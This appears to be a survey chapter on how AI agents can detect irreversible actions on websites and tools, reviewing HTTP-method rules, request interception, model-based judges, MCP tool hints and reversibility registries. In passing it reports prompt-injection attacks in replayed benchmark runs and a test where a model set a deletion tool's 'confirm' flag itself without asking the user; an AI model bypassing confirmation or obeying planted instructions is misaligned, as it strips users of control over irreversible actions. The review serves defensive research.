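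Strictly speaking, an analytics request changes persistent state because it adds a record to a database. *Deemon* (2017) is a tool that looks for security weaknesses in web applications by observing them as they run. In the applications it tested, almost every operation changed state in this strict sense, though some may only have logged what the user did. A relevance filter kept 164 of the 1,186 state-changing operations. Routine logging tends to recur many times within one workflow, so a web agent could also use repetition as a clue that a POST following every click is probably analytics. This clue can mislead, since an agent that adds five kettles to the basket also sends the same kind of request five times.

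An agent could detect two of the misses because it controls the browser. It can compare cookies and local storage before and after an action, and it can record messages sent over a WebSocket. Dihan and colleagues include local storage in their definition of persistent state, but neither check examines it. The unsubscribe link is harder to detect because the browser handles it like any other page visit, and only the wording suggests what it does. A word list could catch "unsubscribe", but a less obvious label would require a model to interpret the page.

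### How often real sites break the convention

The best available estimate of how many state-changing requests use GET comes from security research. In *A preliminary study on the adoption and effectiveness of SameSite cookies*, Compagna, Jonker and colleagues examined state-changing requests in two datasets and found that around 14% used GET. Such requests matter in security because of request forgery, in which an attacker's website makes a visitor's browser send a request to another site where the visitor is logged in. Browsers now withhold login cookies from many of these forged requests, but the default setting still sends the cookies when a link opens a page by GET. This defence fails when a GET request changes state, and so does a detector that relies on the request method.

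A detector that relied on HTTP methods alone would miss about one in seven of those requests. If the same rate applied to irreversible actions, the chance of at least one miss among 20 candidates would be about 95%, compared with 64% for the detector that misses 5%. The rate for irreversible actions may be lower, because developers probably take more care with payments than with, say, display settings. Misses are also likely to cluster by site, since a developer who uses GET for one deletion will probably use it for others.

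In *When POST Becomes GET*, Golinelli, Hannachi and Crispo (2026) measured whether servers enforce the difference between GET and POST. Their program visited 10,000 popular sites without logging in and recorded the POST requests sent by page loads, forms and some buttons. It then resent each suitable request as a GET, with the data moved from the body into the URL. As a control, it sent another GET without the data. A case counted only if the first GET produced a response equivalent to the original POST's and the control did not. Without this control, a server that ignored the data and always returned the same page would have appeared to accept both methods.

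The program found such requests on 407 sites, which is 4.1% of all the sites visited and 14.9% of the 2,734 sites where it could convert and replay at least one POST. They made up 1,228 of 14,244 requests, or 8.6%. Some web frameworks make this behaviour likely by combining data from the address and the body in a single collection, so the same code runs for both methods.

These figures are not a miss rate, because an equivalent response doesn't prove that the request changed anything. Golinelli and colleagues point out that a read-only endpoint may accept both GET and POST on purpose. GraphQL, a language for requesting data from a server, permits both for reads. Their crawler also never logged in, so it could not test most account functions. An agent that clicks the buttons on these sites would still send POST requests, which the second check would register. The risk is greater for an agent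 that writes addresses itself, because it could use GET to trigger a function that the site's own pages only call by POST. WebOperator always allows the model to open an address and treats this as safe.

### Blocking requests before they leave the browser

The second check would be far more useful if it ran slightly earlier, after the click but before the request reaches the site. A browser extension or debugging tool can stop the request at that point, and the system can then inspect its address, method and data, which are much better evidence than a button's label.

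*ClawBench* (2026) tests agents on live websites without letting them complete real transactions. A person first performs each task and marks the request that would complete the transaction, recording its URL pattern, HTTP method and required data. When an agent later triggers a matching request, the system saves the data for grading and blocks the request. All other traffic, including analytics, goes through, so the sites behave normally until the last step.

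In the kettle shop, such a rule would match the POST request that places an order. A search could then click "Place order" on any branch without buying anything. But the rule wouldn't match the requests that add kettles to the basket or redeem a single-use voucher, so those changes would still happen. The benchmark's developers say their protection covers only the task and doesn't guarantee that other browsing has no side effects. They exclude tasks that involve several irreversible writes in a row, uncontrolled changes to account settings, or payments with no safe point for interception.

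The method also requires someone to have completed the task before the agent does. On an unfamiliar site, the agent would need a general rule, such as blocking every request with an unsafe method during exploration. That rule would stop the order and the voucher, but it would also break many pages. Searches sent by POST would return nothing, and a site that loads its content through GraphQL by POST might show empty pages. The rule would still let through state-changing GET requests, and chat messages sent over a WebSocket unless the system intercepted them separately. If the shop updates its basket counter before the server answers, blocking the request can also leave the wrong count on the page.

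*ceLLMate* (2025), a system for restricting what browser agents can do, replaces the general rule with knowledge of the site. It intercepts every HTTP message and looks it up in a sitemap, which links requests to meaningful actions such as adding a product to a basket. A policy then allows or denies each action. With a suitable sitemap, the system can tell a search from an order even if both use POST. The policy can also depend on how often the agent has already sent a request, so a user could allow five basket additions during a search and no orders. The drawback is that somebody has to write and update a sitemap for every site.

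Policies can depend on values from the page, such as the basket total, and these can change between the agent's click and the check. Suppose a user allows orders up to €30, and the agent adds a second kettle and immediately clicks "Place order". If the system still has the old total, it may approve an order for €57. As an interim measure, *ceLLMate* slows down rapid state-changing instructions so the system has time to read the new total. The protection also assumes that no other browser extension with similar privileges is altering requests at the same time.

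A blocked request returns no response, so interception can't help an agent that needs the site's answer. If a shop shows its delivery price only after registration, the agent can't see the price when the system blocks the registration. It then has to decide without the price or let the request through.

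## Asking a model whether an action can be undone

Unlike a rule based on HTTP methods, a language model can take into account the wording of an unsubscribe link, the rest of the page, the user's task and the arguments of a tool call. If the kettle shop prints "valid for one order only" under the voucher field, a model can infer before the browser sends anything that applying the code uses it up.

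Much of what determines reversibility isn't on the page the agent sees. A model can't see whether a shop's server keeps deleted records, whether "Checkout" opens a summary or charges a card, or what refund terms appear on a page the agent hasn't opened. *From Interaction to Impact* (2024), a study of actions in mobile apps, notes that reversibility can also change over time. Some messaging apps let the sender retract a message for only two minutes. A customer can cancel an order before the shop ships it, but has to return the goods afterwards. Even a successful cancellation can trigger a confirmation email that can't be unsent.

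### WebGuard's three risk levels

The largest collection of labelled web actions among these studies comes from Zheng, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *WebGuard*. Trained annotators spent up to an hour on each of 193 real websites looking for actions that change state. They labelled 4,939 actions in all, using three levels:

- **SAFE:** trivial effects that the user can undo at once, such as typing a review without submitting it
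- **LOW:** minor, reversible effects on the user alone, such as adding an item to a basket
- **HIGH:** significant or irreversible effects, often on other people or on money, such as posting a review or deleting an account

The annotators executed an action only if they couldn't judge its effect otherwise, so some labels record a trained person's prediction rather than an observed result.

Models without special training did poorly; the best, GPT-4o, had an average accuracy of 57.5%. Zheng and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model that reads screenshots, on 1,982 of the labelled actions. Its average accuracy rose from 37% to 80%, and its recall for HIGH actions (the share of them it identified) rose from 20% to 76%. The table gives the results for four kinds of test, in percent.

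| Test actions from | Number | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | HIGH recall before | HIGH recall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little-visited websites | 143 | 26.6 | 84.6 | 14.0 | 86.0 |
| New subject areas (social, entertainment) | 1,669 | 38.3 | 75.2 | 22.3 | 66.8 |
| New websites in familiar areas | 650 | 42.8 | 87.8 | 21.1 | 90.2 |
| Familiar websites | 495 | 39.0 | 86.7 | 20.2 | 83.2 |

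In new subject areas, the fine-tuned model still missed a third of the HIGH actions. These scores are out of date, since newer models have long replaced GPT-4o, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the models tested without fine-tuning. The dataset and the types of error are more useful today. For example, one model labelled a "Checkout" button HIGH although it only opened the next step of a booking. In a search, this false alarm could keep the agent from reaching the page that shows the delivery charge.

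*StepGuard* (2026), which checks tool calls for safety before an agent executes them, had a similar problem. Of its 307 false alarms, 43.6% were harmless uses of sensitive tools. Of its 268 misses, 17.5% came from misunderstanding what a tool does or failing to recognise its malicious use.

### Risk and irreversibility are different labels

WebGuard's HIGH level covers actions that are significant or irreversible, and an action can be one without being the other. A search designer therefore can't infer from a 76% recall for HIGH actions what share of irreversible actions the model would catch.

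*From Interaction to Impact* labels impact and reversibility separately. Two annotators agreed on the level of impact in 95.0% of cases but on reversibility in only 55.5%. The reversibility question had five answers, including "instantly reversible" and "multiple steps required", so some disagreements were about how much effort undoing an action would take, not whether it was possible. Still, the result suggests that trained people find reversibility hard to judge from screenshots. The models tested in 2024 matched the final reversibility label in 47% to 67% of cases, depending on the model and prompt.

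A yes-or-no answer also omits the cost of undoing an action. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* suggests that an agent should ask a person before acting if undoing the action would exceed an acceptable budget, as with an order that is expensive to return. If the model only answers "reversible", the agent has no reason to ask.

### InferAct checks the action against the user's request

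An early system for judging actions before execution asked a different question. Fang, Zhu and Gurevych (2024), in *Preemptive Detection and Correction of Misaligned Actions in LLM Agents*, introduced InferAct, which checks whether an action fits what the user wants:

1. A language model reads the agent's actions and observations, without the user's instruction, and infers which task the agent seems to be carrying out.
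2. A second prompt asks whether completing that task would also fulfil the user's request.
3. If it wouldn't, and the agent may still be partway through the task, a third prompt asks whether the agent is on the right track.
4. If the system finds a mismatch, it alerts the user before the agent acts.

In one test, InferAct detected a mismatch when the agent was about to buy custom-sized blackout shades for a user who wanted 66-by-66-inch ones. The comparison in the second step works in one direction only, because buying a grey bench with metal legs fulfils a request for a bench, but buying just any bench doesn't fulfil a request for a grey one.

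InferAct runs only on actions that its developers have listed by hand. In the shopping benchmark, the list contained only "Buy Now". It therefore can't discover irreversible actions on an unfamiliar website. It also approves an irreversible purchase if the product is right, which is appropriate when the agent is ready to commit to an action but not when it is exploring.

Fang and colleagues weight misses and false alarms equally, although they acknowledge that one can do more harm than the other. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, about 71% of the alarms from InferAct's probability-based version were correct in the shopping tasks. But the agent completed only 30% of these tasks without help, so if every failure counts as a wrong purchase, an alarm on every purchase would have been correct 70% of the time. InferAct compared better with this baseline on household tasks, where the agent failed 35%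 of the time and 67% of alarms were correct with Llama-3-70B as the judge.

The alarms still helped in choosing which tasks to review when only some could be reviewed. When a simulated user could check at most half of the shopping tasks and explain the mistakes, the agent's success rate rose from 30.0% to 47.7% over three rounds. It rose to 57.0% when the user checked every task.

### POLAR looks for a way back

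*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) searches for tool calls that would reverse the proposed call, instead of asking a model whether it can be undone. The search makes no additional model calls. It uses a hand-written list of how each tool's effects can be reversed, along with the current state, which the system rebuilds at every turn from the database and the calls already executed.

The list uses five relations, each with its own score. In the table, w (from 0 to 1) is the list author's confidence in the entry, and l is the share lost in a compensation. The examples apply the relations to the kettle shop.

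| Relation | Score | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Another tool exactly reverses the call | w | Add a kettle to the basket, then remove it |
| The call can be reversed while a condition holds | w if it holds, otherwise 0 | Change the quantity while the basket is open |
| Another tool compensates for the call at a loss | w · (1 − l) | Reserve a delivery slot, then cancel it for a fee |
| The call uses up something irreplaceable | 0 | Apply a single-use voucher |
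| The call has an external side effect | 0 | Place the order |

To check a proposal, the system takes its calls in reverse order, looks up a way to reverse each one and combines the results into a recovery sequence π. The sequence scores no higher than its weakest step:

φ(π) = min φ(u), for all steps u in π

Suppose the agent wants to change the quantity in the basket and reserve a delivery slot. With invented weights, the quantity change scores 0.99. The reservation has w = 0.9 and a cancellation loss of 0.2, so it scores 0.9 · (1 − 0.2) = 0.72. The whole proposal also scores 0.72, which is below the threshold of 0.80, so the system rejects it and reports the delivery slot as the reason. If the cancellation loss were 0.1, the score would be 0.9 · 0.9 = 0.81 and the proposal would pass.

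This threshold is too low for a tree search, where a slot that the agent can cancel only for a fee counts as irreversible. About a third of the recovery sequences that passed (316 of 979) depended on compensation, and these scored 0.810 or 0.855. A search would need a threshold above 0.855 to exclude them. The minimum rule also ignores repetition, so ten small fees score the same as one.

Raising the threshold would leave the agent with fewer options. In a separate log of 996 decisions, 70.7% had at least one proposal that met the threshold of 0.80, but only 50.6% had one that met 0.90.

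The system doesn't execute or simulate the recovery sequence, so a high score shows only that the list contains a way to undo the action. If the list's author records that one tool cancels a booking but forgets that the booking also sends an email, the system may approve a call that the agent can't fully undo.

### Better results for airlines, worse for shops

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on the airline, retail and telecom tasks of τ²-Bench with six agent models, most of them small. They compared it with an unguarded agent and with a critic modelled on InferAct, in which GPT-4o-mini judges each state-changing call in two steps. The table shows the results averaged over the six agents, on a scale from 0 to 1.

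| Domain | No check | Two-step critic | POLAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| Retail | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Telecom | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

POLAR beat the critic for all six agents on airline tasks, but for only one of the six in each of the other domains. It also made strong agents worse. The score of the best airline agent, Qwen3.5-27B, fell from 0.660 without a check to 0.541 with POLAR.

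The appendix also contains a simpler critic. A model sees the tool's name and arguments and must answer REVERSIBLE or IRREVERSIBLE. Any other reply blocks the call. Kang and colleagues describe it as an older prompt that they didn't use for the main comparison, and they give no results for it, so the experiment can't show whether POLAR is better than this critic. The prompt also defines compensable actions as reversible, so even a critic that always answered correctly could let a search explore bookings that cost money to cancel.

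The experiment also doesn't show that checking whether an action can be undone caused the improvement. In one variant for airline tasks, the system treated an action as reversible only if another tool could exactly undo it. The airline list had no such tools, so this variant blocked nearly every state-changing call. It improved the result by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system in the same series of tests. Blocking nearly all changes may help a weak agent simply because the agent makes many wrong ones.

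In retail, the system often blocked returns and exchanges, which customers may well have wanted. It scored these calls 0 because they have external side effects. That score is a reasonable judgement of reversibility, but the system then refused the calls instead of postponing them. A search could use the same score to avoid making a return while exploring and still make it at the end, so the retail losses are weak evidence about POLAR's value as an exploration filter.

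Kang and colleagues logged 1,745 blocked decisions but didn't determine which would have done harm, so they can't give a miss rate or a false-alarm rate.

### Why accuracy misleads when irreversible actions are rare

Most actions are harmless. In *From Interaction to Impact*, annotators found at least moderate impact in only 7.80% and 1.86% of the recorded tasks they sampled from two existing datasets of app use. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 actions are irreversible. A model that always answers "reversible" is 98% accurate but misses all 20. A detector that catches 18 of the 20 and wrongly flags 49 reversible actions (5%) is far more useful, although its accuracy is only 94.9%.

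Some real models come close to these useless extremes. In *HINTBench* (2026), which tests whether models recognise risky agent runs, ShieldGemma-9B identified 0.25% of the unsafe runs. Two other models identified 91% to 96% of them but recognised only 7% to 14% of the safe runs as safe. Both error rates are needed to tell such models from good ones.

Ranking models by accuracy can also be misleading, because a more accurate model may identify fewer HIGH actions. On WebGuard's new subject areas, o3 reached 68.1% accuracy in one set-up but identified only 32.4% of HIGH actions, while GPT-4o-mini reached 57.5% accuracy and identified 55.9% of them. Zheng and colleagues don't report how many harmless actions each model labelled HIGH, so these figures aren't enough to decide which one a search should use.

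Dangerous actions are often far more common in test sets than in ordinary use. In *OSGuard*, Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026) asked models to classify 324 proposed computer actions as allowed, unrelated or unsafe, and 40% of them were unsafe. The best model was 79.9% accurate. When it supervised an agent on 45 complete tasks, the number completed unsafely fell only from 17 to 15. These tasks contained hidden risks, such as files that an obvious shortcut would overwrite, and the models were much less accurate on actions from such tasks.

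### A precise question reduces both errors

The most recent study, *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026), also reports both error rates. It tested 22 decision models, which return a probability for each question without generating text, and two general language models. The models checked coding agents' tool calls against rules such as "permanently deletes data" and "messages another person". Several of the most important rules concern irreversibility, though others do not. Some of the calls only looked dangerous, such as a dry run or a move to the trash.

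Given a one-sentence definition of each rule, the decision model Jev 1.14 detected 89.3% of rule violations and raised a false alarm on 2.49% of the rules that didn't apply. Because the system checked 23 rules at once, it interrupted 77 of 252 harmless actions, or 30.6%. If the false alarms had been independent of each other, it would have interrupted about 44%.

Beno then added examples of what each rule covers and what it doesn't. Recall rose to 98.2%, false alarms per rule fell to 0.83%, and interruptions fell to 4.8%. The share of dangerous actions in which the model detected no violations fell from 3.1% to 1.3%. The one-word prompt has a similar weakness to the short definitions because it leaves the model to decide difficult cases, such as a deletion that can be reversed for 30 days.

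Part of the gain probably comes from matching the labels. Beno, who sells a product of this kind, used synthetic tool calls, and language models wrote and checked the labels using a detailed rulebook. The examples showed the tested models the rulebook's boundaries between labels. On 16 new scenarios, Jev's recall was slightly lower, at 95.6%.

Asking a model a good question doesn't help if the evidence is missing from its input. When Beno cut long tool calls after 16 kilobytes, recall on 20 such actions fell from 100% to 65.2% for ten of the models. A web agent that shortens long pages to save money could lose the refund terms in the same way.

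If the miss rate of 1.3% also applied to irreversible web actions and the misses were independent, a search with 20 irreversible candidates would have a 23% chance of exploring at least one. At a miss rate of 5%, the chance would be 64%.

Asking a model directly can also fail even when its input contains the answer. In *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026), a test with simulated robots, vision-language models were almost unable to predict irreversible states when asked. A simple classifier trained on a model's internal image features predicted them accurately, but it didn't generalize to different kinds of task.

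### The cost of one more call per candidate

The tree search by Koh and colleagues can generate close to a hundred candidates for one task, and each would need an extra model call. At the prices and typical speeds in Beno's tests, a hundred checks in a row would take about 12 seconds and cost 5 cents with Jev. With Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small general model, they would take about 140 seconds and cost 20 cents. A critic that makes two calls per candidate, like the one in the POLAR experiment, would roughly double these figures, and screenshots would probably cost more than Beno's text inputs.

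This is acceptable for a search that already takes 13 minutes per shopping task, as Koh and colleagues' did. The system can check all the candidates on a page at the same time, which reduces the delay but not the price. A search that bans irreversible actions needs to check only the actions it is about to execute. WebOperator has to classify every candidate, even though it executes only one action per round, because it explores the safe ones first.

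A designer could make fewer model calls by sending the model only the actions that a simple rule has already flagged. The model could correct the rule's false alarms, such as a harmless search that the agent submits by pressing Enter. But it couldn't correct the rule's misses, such as an unsubscribe link that the rule treats as safe, because it would never receive them. To catch those, the system would also have to send the model the unflagged actions, which are far more numerous.

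Storing the answer for each button also saves model calls, since "Add to basket" appears on every product page. But a wrong answer would then apply to every page with that button. A stored answer can also go out of date, for example when the shop ships an order that the agent could have cancelled an hour earlier.

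## Declared tool labels and allowlists

A developer can label each tool once, before the agent runs, instead of asking a model about every candidate action. This suits agents that call named tools rather than clicking on web pages. If the kettle shop offers tools called "search products", "add to basket" and "place order", a search program can look up each tool's label to decide whether to explore it. But one wrong label affects every call to that tool.

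### The four hints of the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. A server offers the tools, each with a name, a description and a list of arguments. The host, the application that runs the agent, passes the model's calls to the server. Since March 2025, servers have been able to attach four optional hints to each tool. The table below is based on MCP's *Class ToolAnnotations*, a developer reference page.

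| Hint | Meaning if true | Value if the server omits it |
|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool changes nothing in its environment | False |
| destructiveHint | The tool may make destructive changes (if false, it only adds things) | True |
| idempotentHint | Repeating the call with the same arguments has no further effect | False |
| openWorldHint | The tool may deal with an open-ended set of outside parties, as a web search does | True |

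The defaults are cautious. A host that follows them treats a tool without hints as one that may destroy data and affect outside systems.

MCP uses "destructive" in yet another sense, as the opposite of "additive". An honest developer could set destructiveHint to false for "place order", because it adds an order to the shop's records. Removing a kettle from the basket deletes an entry, so the hint would be true, although the agent can put the kettle back. A search that relied on this hint could explore the purchase and avoid the harmless removal.

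The read-only hint is more useful, because a tool that changes nothing leaves nothing to undo. But a search also has to identify which changes it can reverse, and the hints provide no way to record that "remove from basket" undoes "add to basket". Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, compared the hints with the information a program needs to recover from errors and found no hint for how to compensate for a call, stage it, or check whether it took effect.

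The server's developer writes the hints, and the protocol doesn't enforce them, so a server can label a tool read-only and still let it delete files. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project's blog post on the hints therefore tells hosts to distrust the hints unless they trust the server, and to base safety guarantees on controls such as sandboxing. The July 2026 changelog from Model Context Protocol (2026) lists no change to the four hints.

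Many servers don't use the hints at all. Trofimov and Novikov examined 98,291 tools on 4,838 servers and found at least one hint on 74.0% of them. But one publisher supplied 45% of the tools, all with the full set of hints. Without that publisher, the share was 52.8%. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) reports that 195 of 400 randomly chosen servers started, and that 58.8% of their 2,766 tools had no hints. Of the 194 servers that offered any tools, 72 had hints on every tool and 122 had hints on none.

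### Excluding every tool that isn't on the list

An allowlist excludes unlabelled tools, because the search may explore only the listed actions. This may needlessly exclude a reversible tool that nobody has examined, but it keeps the search from running an unexamined tool that is irreversible. A blocklist permits every tool it doesn't name, so if the shop adds a tool called "express checkout", the search may buy a kettle with it before the developer has updated the list.

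Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, estimated the downside of such a default. They paired 269 destructive tools with 25 open-source applications that can call them, and read the source code to see whether a person would have to approve the call. Their definition of "destructive" covers irreversible deletion, sending messages, moving money and running arbitrary commands, which is much closer to "irreversible" than MCP's definition.

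With the applications' default settings, 60.7% of the pairs had no enforced human approval. If every application required approval before using any tool not labelled read-only or non-destructive, the share would fall to 5.4%, made up of pairs involving destructive tools that their servers label as safe. The 5.4% is probably too low, because the program that collected the tools missed many destructive ones. When Yao and colleagues included those and widened the group to 41 hosts, at least 10.6% of pairs remained without approval.

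Using the hints this way would cause many false alarms. Among tools that looked dangerous but were not destructive, the share of pairs in which the application asks the user for approval would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%. This figure excludes tools that looked harmless, so it overstates how often users would have to approve ordinary reads. Few hosts use the hints this way today, and labelling a tool destructive made no difference in 39 of the 41.

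During a search, the program can skip tools that aren't on the allowlist without interrupting anyone, but the agent then doesn't see their results. If the list contains only read-only tools, the agent can't see the kettle shop's delivery charge. A developer who knows the shop can do better by listing "add to basket" and "remove from basket" together and having the search call "remove from basket" before it leaves the branch. Someone has to write that rule by hand, because the hints can't supply it.

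### Why the arguments matter

A label for a whole tool is too coarse if the tool's effect depends on its arguments. A database tool may accept any command in the query language SQL. An allowlist of commands that begin with SELECT, which normally retrieve data, can still let changes through because a SELECT command can call a function that changes data. If the shop's database contains a function that cancels orders, "SELECT cancel_order(1042)" cancels order 1042. In the database PostgreSQL, even the built-in function "nextval" changes state by using up a number from a counter, and rolling back the transaction doesn't return the number.

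Waghmare and Sufi warn against trusting the word SELECT for this reason. Their classifier, a program that looks up labels without using a model, handles arguments in three steps:

1. It starts with the tool's base class, which reflects the broadest effect the tool can have.
2. It goes through a list of rules in order, and the first rule that matches the arguments sets the class.
3. If an argument is missing or no rule matches, the base class applies.

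They recommend that a rule lower a call's class only when the call matches a narrow, known form. The absence of words such as "DELETE" is not enough. This applies an allowlist to the call's arguments, and like other allowlists it errs on the side of caution, since an unusual but harmless query keeps the stricter class.

The rules passed all 738 checks, but Waghmare and Sufi derived the expected answers from the same rules, so the checks show only that the program follows the rules, not that the rules are right. A tool's arguments are easy to overlook when labeling it. In a review of the labels, an AI assistant proposed "no effect" for a tool that searches a web page because it had missed an option that names an output file.

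Some tools have an argument meant to make them safer. A deletion tool may have a "dry run" option, which only shows what it would delete, or it may refuse to act unless "confirm" is set to true. A search can explore the tool as long as the dry run is on. But the confirmation argument offers little protection, because the model sets it itself. In one of Yao and colleagues' tests, a user asked DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to delete a note, and the model set "confirm" to true on its first call in 135 of 160 runs, without asking the user.

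### Five classes from no effect to irreversible

Waghmare and Sufi replace the hints with five classes that describe how an agent could recover from a call. In November 2026, their registry covered 536 tools on 20 MCP servers. The examples below are from the kettle shop, and the last column gives the number of tools in each class.

| Class | Condition | Example | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The call changes nothing outside the agent | Look up a price | 333 |
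| R1, restorable | The agent can restore the recorded earlier state, and no outsider has seen the change | Put a kettle in the basket | 31 |
| R2, compensable | A known further action leads to an acceptable state at a limited cost | Reserve a delivery slot and cancel it for a fee | 18 |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Close an account that only the shop's staff can reopen | 39 |
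| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall the effect or make up for it | Send a message to the seller | 115 |

By default, the software asks for approval for tools in class R2 or above. A search can exclude the same classes, since R2 to R4 all count as irreversible for its purposes. The software puts a tool in R4 if no record or trusted hint covers it, so R0 and R1 form an allowlist.

Adding restorable tools to the harmless ones would expand this allowlist only from 333 tools to 364, so a search on these servers would gain little from distinguishing reversible changes from irreversible ones. A shop's basket may be an unusually favourable case for making that distinction.

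The registry's classes are less strict than a search needs when a change sends a notification as a side effect, because the class depends on whether the agent can reverse the change, not the notification. Moving a calendar appointment could therefore count as restorable even if the calendar emails every guest. A search that tried three dates would restore the appointment, but the guests would have received a series of confusing emails.

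A developer can also lower a tool's class by arranging a backup. The declaration must state what the system saves, how to restore it and how long the copy lasts. Before the call runs, the system must confirm that the copy exists. If saving fails, the stricter class applies. This works for a private file but not for a payment or a message.

### Where hints and registry disagree

To compare the two systems, Waghmare and Sufi converted MCP hints into classes. A read-only tool becomes R0. A tool that changes something becomes R4 if it is open-world, R3 if it is closed-world and destructive, and R1 if it is closed-world and not destructive. No combination of hints leads to R2.

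The converted hints matched the registry for 363 of the 481 tools with comparable hints and differed for 118, about one in four. Many of these differences don't affect a search, because it matters only whether a tool is above or below the approval threshold. By the registry's standard, the hints were too lax for 20 tools and too strict for 41.

The published counts also allow a comparison with the simpler rule of exploring only tools with the read-only hint. The registry classifies 150 of the 481 tools as R2 or above and the other 331 as R0 or R1.

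| Rule for exploring a tool | Irreversible tools let through (of 150) | Other tools excluded (of 331) |
|---|---|---|
| The converted hints give R0 or R1 | 20 | 41 |
| The read-only hint is true | 10 | 49 |

The simpler rule halves the number of misses and adds only eight false alarms, because the hints label just 18 of the tools as closed-world and non-destructive, and the registry classifies ten of those as irreversible. A search that has only hints should therefore rely on "read-only" and ignore "non-destructive". It would still explore ten tools that the registry puts in R4.

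These figures count disagreements, and the registry may be wrong in some cases. Its labels are drafts that Waghmare and Sufi produced with AI assistance. Sufi reviewed a sample of 150 tools and left two unrated for lack of evidence. His ratings matched the registry's for only 75 of the other 148 tools, and were higher for 67 and lower for six. The review was not an independent check either, because Sufi approved an AI system's proposals in batches for 139 of the ratings.

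The disagreement was greatest over restorable tools, where it matters most for a search. The sample contained all 31 tools that the registry calls restorable, and Sufi agreed with that label for one of them. He placed 15 in R2, ten in R3 and five in R4, so a search that followed his ratings would exclude 30 of the 31. Some of the disagreement came from different assumptions, such as whether an outsider might see the change. Sufi agreed more often with the labels for harmless tools, keeping 28 of the 34 he reviewed in R0. For now, it is safer to build an allowlist from tools with no effect and to add a restorable one only after testing its undo procedure. Waghmare and Sufi's undo experiments found an exception for one tool in R1.

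### A replay of 1,209 harmless runs

Waghmare and Sufi then estimated how often different rules would interrupt an agent. They replayed recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, on two benchmarks. The 1,209 runs with no attempted attack on the agent contained 8,761 tool calls, mostly from customer service. For each call, they checked whether a rule would have required approval.

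Another 949 runs contained planted instructions meant to mislead the agent. In 29 of these, the attack succeeded and the researchers could identify the action responsible. The table compares requiring confirmation before every state-changing call, requiring it only before high-severity calls, and using the five-class system with an extra guard. Once the agent has read any data, the guard treats every call that could send data out as irreversible.

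| Rule | Approval requests in harmless runs | Successful harmless runs without a request (of 770) | Attack actions caught (of 29) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask before every state change | 1,895 | 118 | 18 |
| Ask only if severity is high | 1,087 | 312 | 9 |
| Five classes with guard | 1,904 | 119 | 29 |

The five classes led to exactly as many requests as the plain read/write rule in each of the 1,112 customer-service runs. Either few of the changes in those tasks were reversible, or the researchers mapped the benchmark's tools too strictly. The high-severity rule led to far fewer requests, but it also caught only half as many attack actions as the read/write rule.

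The guard caught 11 more attack actions than the read/write rule, all because it treated web visits as a way to leak data. When the researchers counted web visits as ordinary reads, the guard caught 18, the same number as the rule. These results are about attacks, but they support the earlier point that a read-only call can have an irreversible effect.

A replay can't show how an agent or a user would have reacted. If a user had refused a call, the agent might have tried something else or given up, but the replay still counts the calls the agent originally made after that point. It also can't show whether users would have read the requests or simply approved them, or how much harm the rule would have prevented.

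The recorded agent followed a single path instead of searching, so many of the 1,895 state changes were probably steps that the task required, not false alarms that the agent should have explored. About 78% of the calls only read data, which is the more useful result for search. An agent that explored these calls freely and held back every state change would have had to make 1.6 commitments per run on average. But an agent that tries alternatives would make different calls, and the replay doesn't measure how many tasks it would complete.

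### Labels against confidence in SPECMEM

A system could also do without labels and execute an action early whenever its confidence that the action is right is high enough. *SPECMEM*, from October 2026, tests this in a simulation. Its system speeds up an agent by storing each user's earlier tool calls and proposing a similar one as a draft before the model finishes writing its own. If the system also executes the draft at once, it saves time, but a wrong draft may do damage before the model's own call shows the mistake.

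Each tool is labeled as safe or unsafe to run early. The gate runs drafted calls to safe tools immediately and holds the others until the model confirms them. The simulation used seven safe tools and 14 unsafe ones, such as tools for transferring money or deleting a database table. Each stream had 400 calls, 45% of them to unsafe tools. The draft was always the user's last call to the same tool, so it was wrong whenever the user meant a different object. For example, a user who deleted one table last week and wants to delete another today would get a draft that names the old table.

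The table shows averages over five streams. The confidence rule ran an unsafe draft only if the new request's similarity to the remembered one was above 0.7.

| Rule | Wrong irreversible actions | Early executions without irreversible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Execute every accepted draft | 124 | 255 |
| Require high similarity | 40 | 244 |
| Require a "safe" label | 0 | 214 |

The gate delayed about 41 correct calls per stream (255 minus 214). These calls still ran after the model confirmed them, so the user lost only a little time.

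Raising the confidence threshold wouldn't have solved the problem. In a separate test on recorded requests, wrong drafts reached similarities of up to 0.9995, and between 33% and 60% of them passed a threshold of 0.9. The requests "delete the March table" and "delete the May table" are almost identical but delete different tables. A tree search that chose which actions to explore based on the model's confidence in them would have a similar weakness.

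The gate has zero wrong actions by design because it never runs unsafe tools early, but this assumes that every label is correct. By the registry's standard, the MCP hints were too lax for 20 of 150 irreversible tools. If the gate's labels were wrong for the same share of unsafe calls, it would let through roughly 17 of the 124 wrong actions. That is still fewer than the 40 under the confidence rule, which would do better only if the gate's labels were wrong for about a third of the unsafe calls.

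*SPECMEM*'s labels would also be too lax for a tree search, because they count a tool as safe even if the system can only compensate for its effects.

### Whether small models learn to respect labels

In *SPECMEM*, a program enforces the labels and the model doesn't need to understand them. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, tested whether a model can learn to respect them itself. They built EffectWorld, a simulated environment in which every tool has one of four declared effects:

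- **Pure:** the tool only calculates, for example the date of next Friday.
- **Read:** it looks at data without changing them.
- **Write:** it makes a change that the agent can correct later, such as adding an item to a basket.
- **Destructive:** it deletes data, reaches other people or moves money.

One labeling scheme classifies tools by their consequences. It counts sending an email as destructive because the recipient has read it, even though the mailbox only gains a message. This classification suits a search much better than MCP's distinction between destructive and additive changes.

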